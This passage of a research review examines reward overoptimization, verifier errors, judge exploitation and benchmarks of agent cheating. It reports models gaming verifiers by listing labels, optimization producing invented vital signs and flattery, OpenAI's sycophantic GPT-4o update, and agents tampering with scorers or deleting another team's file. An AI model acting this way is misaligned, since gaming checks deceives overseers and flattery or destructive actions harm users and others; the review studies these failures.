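In the first task, the agent without a bonus had the correct objective but almost never succeeded. Giving it as many total episodes as the revised version raised its success rate only to 5%. The agent did far better with a bonus, even though the bonus wasn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. In the last two tasks, the bonuses hurt performance, but the success rates don't show whether they changed the best policy or just slowed learning. None of the five main conditions used a potential-based version of the same bonuses, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

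For the Hopper walker, longer training raised the return more than revised bonuses did. The return was 453 without a bonus, 472 with revised bonuses, and 882 with 60% more training and no bonus.

The revisions may matter less than they appear to in the table, because the model received the list of common mistakes only when it was revising. When Wang and colleagues gave three models the same detailed instructions from the start, revision made no statistically significant difference in any of six comparisons, after correction for multiple tests. With those instructions, Claude Opus 5's first attempts reached 91% on the key-and-door task.

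### How the researchers chose the proxies

None of these experiments can show how often real proxies fail. Karwowski and colleagues' figure of 19.3% is for randomly drawn rewards, and mixing them differently would give a different figure. People choose real proxies deliberately, which may make them better than random ones, but real tasks offer many more ways to exploit an error.

Laidlaw and colleagues took their traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators from an earlier study of reward hacking, so training without a penalty predictably failed in all three. The true rewards are also formulas that researchers wrote. The pandemic formula, for example, gives political cost a fixed weight, and a real government might choose a different one. Bakshi and Bose used real human comparisons, which is closer to practice, but the two of them made all the comparisons for the robot arm themselves.

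## Evidence from language models in experiments and in use

Having people rate a language model's answers throughout training would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the human judge. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

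The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N selection. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains. The best-of-N curve peaks at a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the maximum gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

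Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of every proxy gain is also a gain in the gold score, however hard we optimize.

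Gao and colleagues also found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not training included a KL penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the penalty weight β only determines where the policy stops along a fixed path. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

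### Other methods and more data

DPO has no separate reward model, but it overoptimizes too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, a well-known weakness of preference training, did not remove the overoptimization.

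Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no policy can gain more than

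σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the rest, and the best of n normal draws is only about σ√(2 log n) above average.

This theorem limits how high the true reward can go but doesn't explain why it falls. To show that the bound is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, the average proxy reward equals the average true reward for every policy, so optimizing the proxy further never lowers the average true reward. The fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments must therefore come from differences between real reward models and this ideal.

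Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold gain was roughly linear in √log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for noise-free labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. A line in log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

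### Reward errors that do no harm

In all these curves, the gap between proxy and target counts as harmful. Shang and colleagues, cited earlier on mediocre outputs, also identify errors that make almost no difference to policy gradient training. In their simplest setting, training raises an answer's score at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward.

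Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. Training raises the mediocre answer's score about 89 times as fast as the best one's, so it can take a long time to favour the best answer even when the rewards are correct.

The same formula shows which errors are usually harmless:

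- *The wrong reward is below the policy's starting average.* The answer then loses probability anyway, so it matters little whether its reward is −1 or −0.9. This assumes that it isn't actually the best answer and that the model doesn't treat it much like answers with high rewards.
- *The starting policy almost never produces the answer.* Its small probability keeps its effect on training small.

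The second kind of error is harmless only for a limited time. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the maximum initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time. In a simple case with rewards between −1 and 1, the initial probability must be below about 5 in 10 million to keep the final policy within 1% of the correctly trained one. Doubling the training time lowers this limit to about 2 in 100 billion.

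Training therefore may not reach the optimum of the reward it uses. In the earlier example, where the starting policy produces an overrated answer once in a trillion attempts, the proxy's best policy is worthless, but a training run of limited length may still end with a good policy. Training on exactly the right reward can also stall at a mediocre answer.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to improve on *ranking accuracy*, the usual measure of a reward model. Ranking accuracy is how often the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Their *harm-aware* version ignores a mistake if every rejected answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations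 stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The predictions were much worse when they measured accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench2, instead of on the training prompts.

They also tested partial credit on prompts with two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. The two rewards have the same optimum if a response can meet both requirements. But when the starting model met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some other cases, only partial credit worked.

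### Wrong answers that pass the check

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. A verifier can still accept wrong answers, such as code that fails only on inputs the tests omit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study what happens when a verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

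If the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the rate of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues show that this rate falls whenever the loss from the higher share of wrong answers outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

Every policy whose answers always pass is optimal for such a verifier. The intended policy is one of these optima, but they all earn the same reward, so the starting policy and the training process determine which one training reaches. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting policy gives 10% probability to the correct answer, 60% to a wrong answer that passes, and 30% to a wrong answer that fails. If each answer has its own adjustable score, training raises the score of the wrong answer that passes six times as fast as the correct answer's. The correct answer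 loses probability from the start, although it earns the full reward. If the 10% and 60% were swapped, training would favour the correct answer.

A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted wrong answers even more. Moya and colleagues describe a case from inductive reasoning, where models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often listed each example's label instead, and the verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the labels.

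They also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone. The prompts, answers and verifier results would look the same whichever of the accepted answers were correct. So no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing correct ones, and neither can a KL penalty. In the theorem, a guarantee must hold for every possible labelling of the accepted answers as right or wrong, however implausible. A programmer who reads the code can rule out most of these labellings, but only by using knowledge from outside the record.

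Moya and colleagues therefore audit selected answers to find out whether they are correct, and adjust training based on the results. In their language-model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed this.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimize a proxy without changing a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares weight training with selecting among sampled answers and with rewriting a prompt. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a language-model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

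The three methods differ in how easily they can exploit a rare error. If the base model produces an exploit once in a million answers, choosing the best of 1,000 samples finds it only about 0.1% of the time. Training the weights or adding a single sentence to the prompt can make the same exploit common. Limiting the prompt's length does not limit the KL divergence from the base model.

However, Wahi shows that a larger change in behaviour isn't necessarily more dangerous. A small change can move probability onto a serious error close to the starting policy, while a large one can move it towards answers that the judge scores accurately. Wahi supports this with mathematical examples and published cases, not new experiments on language models.

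### Choosing which answers to label

Developers can correct a faulty judge with a few expert labels before they optimize against it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers the experts should label. For a KL penalty of weight β, they prove that

penalized regret ≤ C × (variance of the remaining error) / (2β)

The variance is over the distribution from which the labelled answers come. C is large if training might produce a policy that makes some answer much more likely than it is in that distribution. C can be enormous when the labelled answers come from the starting model.

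Their solution, *envelope sampling*, starts with a model optimized against the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to its rarer answers. They prove that this minimizes the worst-case C if the true reward and the corrected judge both stay close to the uncorrected judge, but they concede that developers usually can't verify this condition.

The researchers tested the method on clinical notes. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, so it also overrated notes with made-up vital signs. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against the revised judge for 128 updates.

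| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Starting model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage but barely improved on the untrained model. The quality scores came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians.

In a second test, a judge rewarded a model for agreeing with a user's wrong answers to trivia questions. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After the researchers corrected the judge with 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%. With 256 envelope samples, it was 2.1%. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the optimum exactly without training a model. This isolates the effect of the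 labels but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier company post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

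Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.7 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 1 on user ratings.

| Weight on the primary signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.92 |

If two changes each took 30 percentage points from the primary signal, the honest answer would still score higher than the flattering answer after either change alone, but the flattering answer would become optimal after both.

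OpenAI's checks did not stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but these trials used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so they shared a weakness with the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

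This case shows that a proxy based on real human judgements can favour behaviour that the developer does not want, and that tests can miss it. It doesn't show that the ratings caused the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Isolating the cause would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the ratings, and the company has reported no such comparison.

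### Cheating rates across models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines the tracker's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

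| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All these models had opportunities to cheat, but their cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80. This supports the earlier point from Skalse and colleagues that a hackable objective does not guarantee hacking. The differences may come from the training rewards, other training data, extra training against cheating, or how each model interprets ambiguous instructions. Comparing finished products can't separate these causes.

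The rates also depend on the tasks and the method of detection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor that can miss cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of attempted cheating between 7.8% and 14.1% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on the specific training techniques, including alignment training, and not just on a model's abilities. This is plausible, but testing it would require models that differ in only one technique.

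### Which assumptions people check

Some conditions in the theorems concern the training program, so a developer can verify them directly, for example by reading the code to check whether a shaping potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Other conditions concern human judgement or the behaviour of a policy that doesn't exist yet, and these are much harder to check.

| Assumption | What developers or researchers can check | What remains uncertain |
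|---|---|---|
| The reward error is small for every answer | Accuracy on sampled answers | Errors on answers that become common only after training |
| Extreme reward errors are rare enough for a KL penalty to work | The tails of a few reward models' scores | Errors too rare to sample |
| Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model | Repeated comparisons among the same three answers | Preferences over answers that nobody compared |
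| The model class contains the optimum | Whether a larger or modified model does better | Whether the optimum is in the class |
| Training reaches the optimum | Results in small problems with a known solution | How far a large model is from its optimum |

The experiments with gold models do not test whether people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gao and colleagues always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better, and Aouad and colleagues generated their noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model.

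The theorems also take the target objective as given. This holds in gold-model experiments because the gold model's score is the target. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments therefore leave out a second source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they want. The ChatGPT ratings may have had this gap. A thumbs-up can accurately record that a user liked an answer, but users can like flattery, so a reward model that predicted every rating perfectly could still reward it.
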